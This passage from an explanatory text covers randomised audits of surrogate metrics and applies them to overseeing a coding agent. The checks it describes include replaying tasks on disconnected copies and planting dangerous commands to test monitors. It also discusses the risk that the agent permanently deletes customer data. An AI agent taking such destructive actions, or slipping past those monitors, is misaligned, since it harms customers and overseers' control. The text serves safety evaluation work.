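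This is a serious objection to an absolute limit, but a weaker one to a comparison between the two agents. The company should hold the old agent to the same standard, and in this example the new agent's upper bound of 7.8 is below the old agent's lower bound of 8.1. The company can also make the limit easier to meet by reducing the damage a failure can do, for example by keeping backups out of the agent's reach. If a failure would be catastrophic and impossible to contain, the choice depends on how much benefit people would give up to avoid a risk they cannot measure, which cannot be determined statistically.

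### Checking the surrogate after release

Once a company trusts a surrogate enough to release changes without a live test, it stops collecting the data that could show the surrogate has failed. Under the ship, test or kill rule, only changes with middling surrogate scores go to a live test. Schultzberg proves that the results of those tests are compatible with any rate of harm among changes released on their scores alone.

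The remedy is a *randomised audit*, in which the company runs a live test on a random sample of the changes it would otherwise have released without one. The sample has to be random so that the audited changes represent the rest.

Schultzberg simulated a product team that considered 150 changes per period. At some point, large improvements in the surrogate stopped producing equally large real benefits and could do harm. Without audits, the team kept releasing about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them had no benefit or did harm, although the release rule was supposed to limit this share to 10%. Monitoring the ordinary live tests detected the shift in only 1.7% of runs. Auditing 40% of releases detected it in 96% of runs, typically after three or four periods, and reduced the number of bad releases after the shift from 59 to 23 per run.

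Old release records can have a similar gap if a company ran live tests only on changes that had passed an earlier check. Those changes have unusually similar surrogate scores, so the usual correction for noise can subtract more variation than the data contain. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this made the surrogate look perfect (R² = 1) when the true R² was 0.6.

For the coding agent, the company can audit recoverable deletions among customers with protected backups, but it cannot audit permanent losses and needs substitutes. It can have the agent repeat a random sample of live tasks on a fresh copy of the customer's system, disconnected from the real one. This keeps the tasks up to date, but the copy cannot reproduce every outside service. The company can also plant dangerous commands at random times to check that its monitors still catch them, and investigate every near miss to see which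 safeguard prevented the loss.

Evidence from before release should also expire. Srivastava proposes giving each piece of evidence an end date and a list of the components it depends on. A new backup tool would then invalidate the evidence that backups survive, but not the evidence about which commands the agent issues. The company would have to repeat the backup tests before relying on them again.

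None of these substitutes measures permanent losses directly. If recoverable losses stop predicting permanent ones, the company may not find out until a customer's data is permanently lost.
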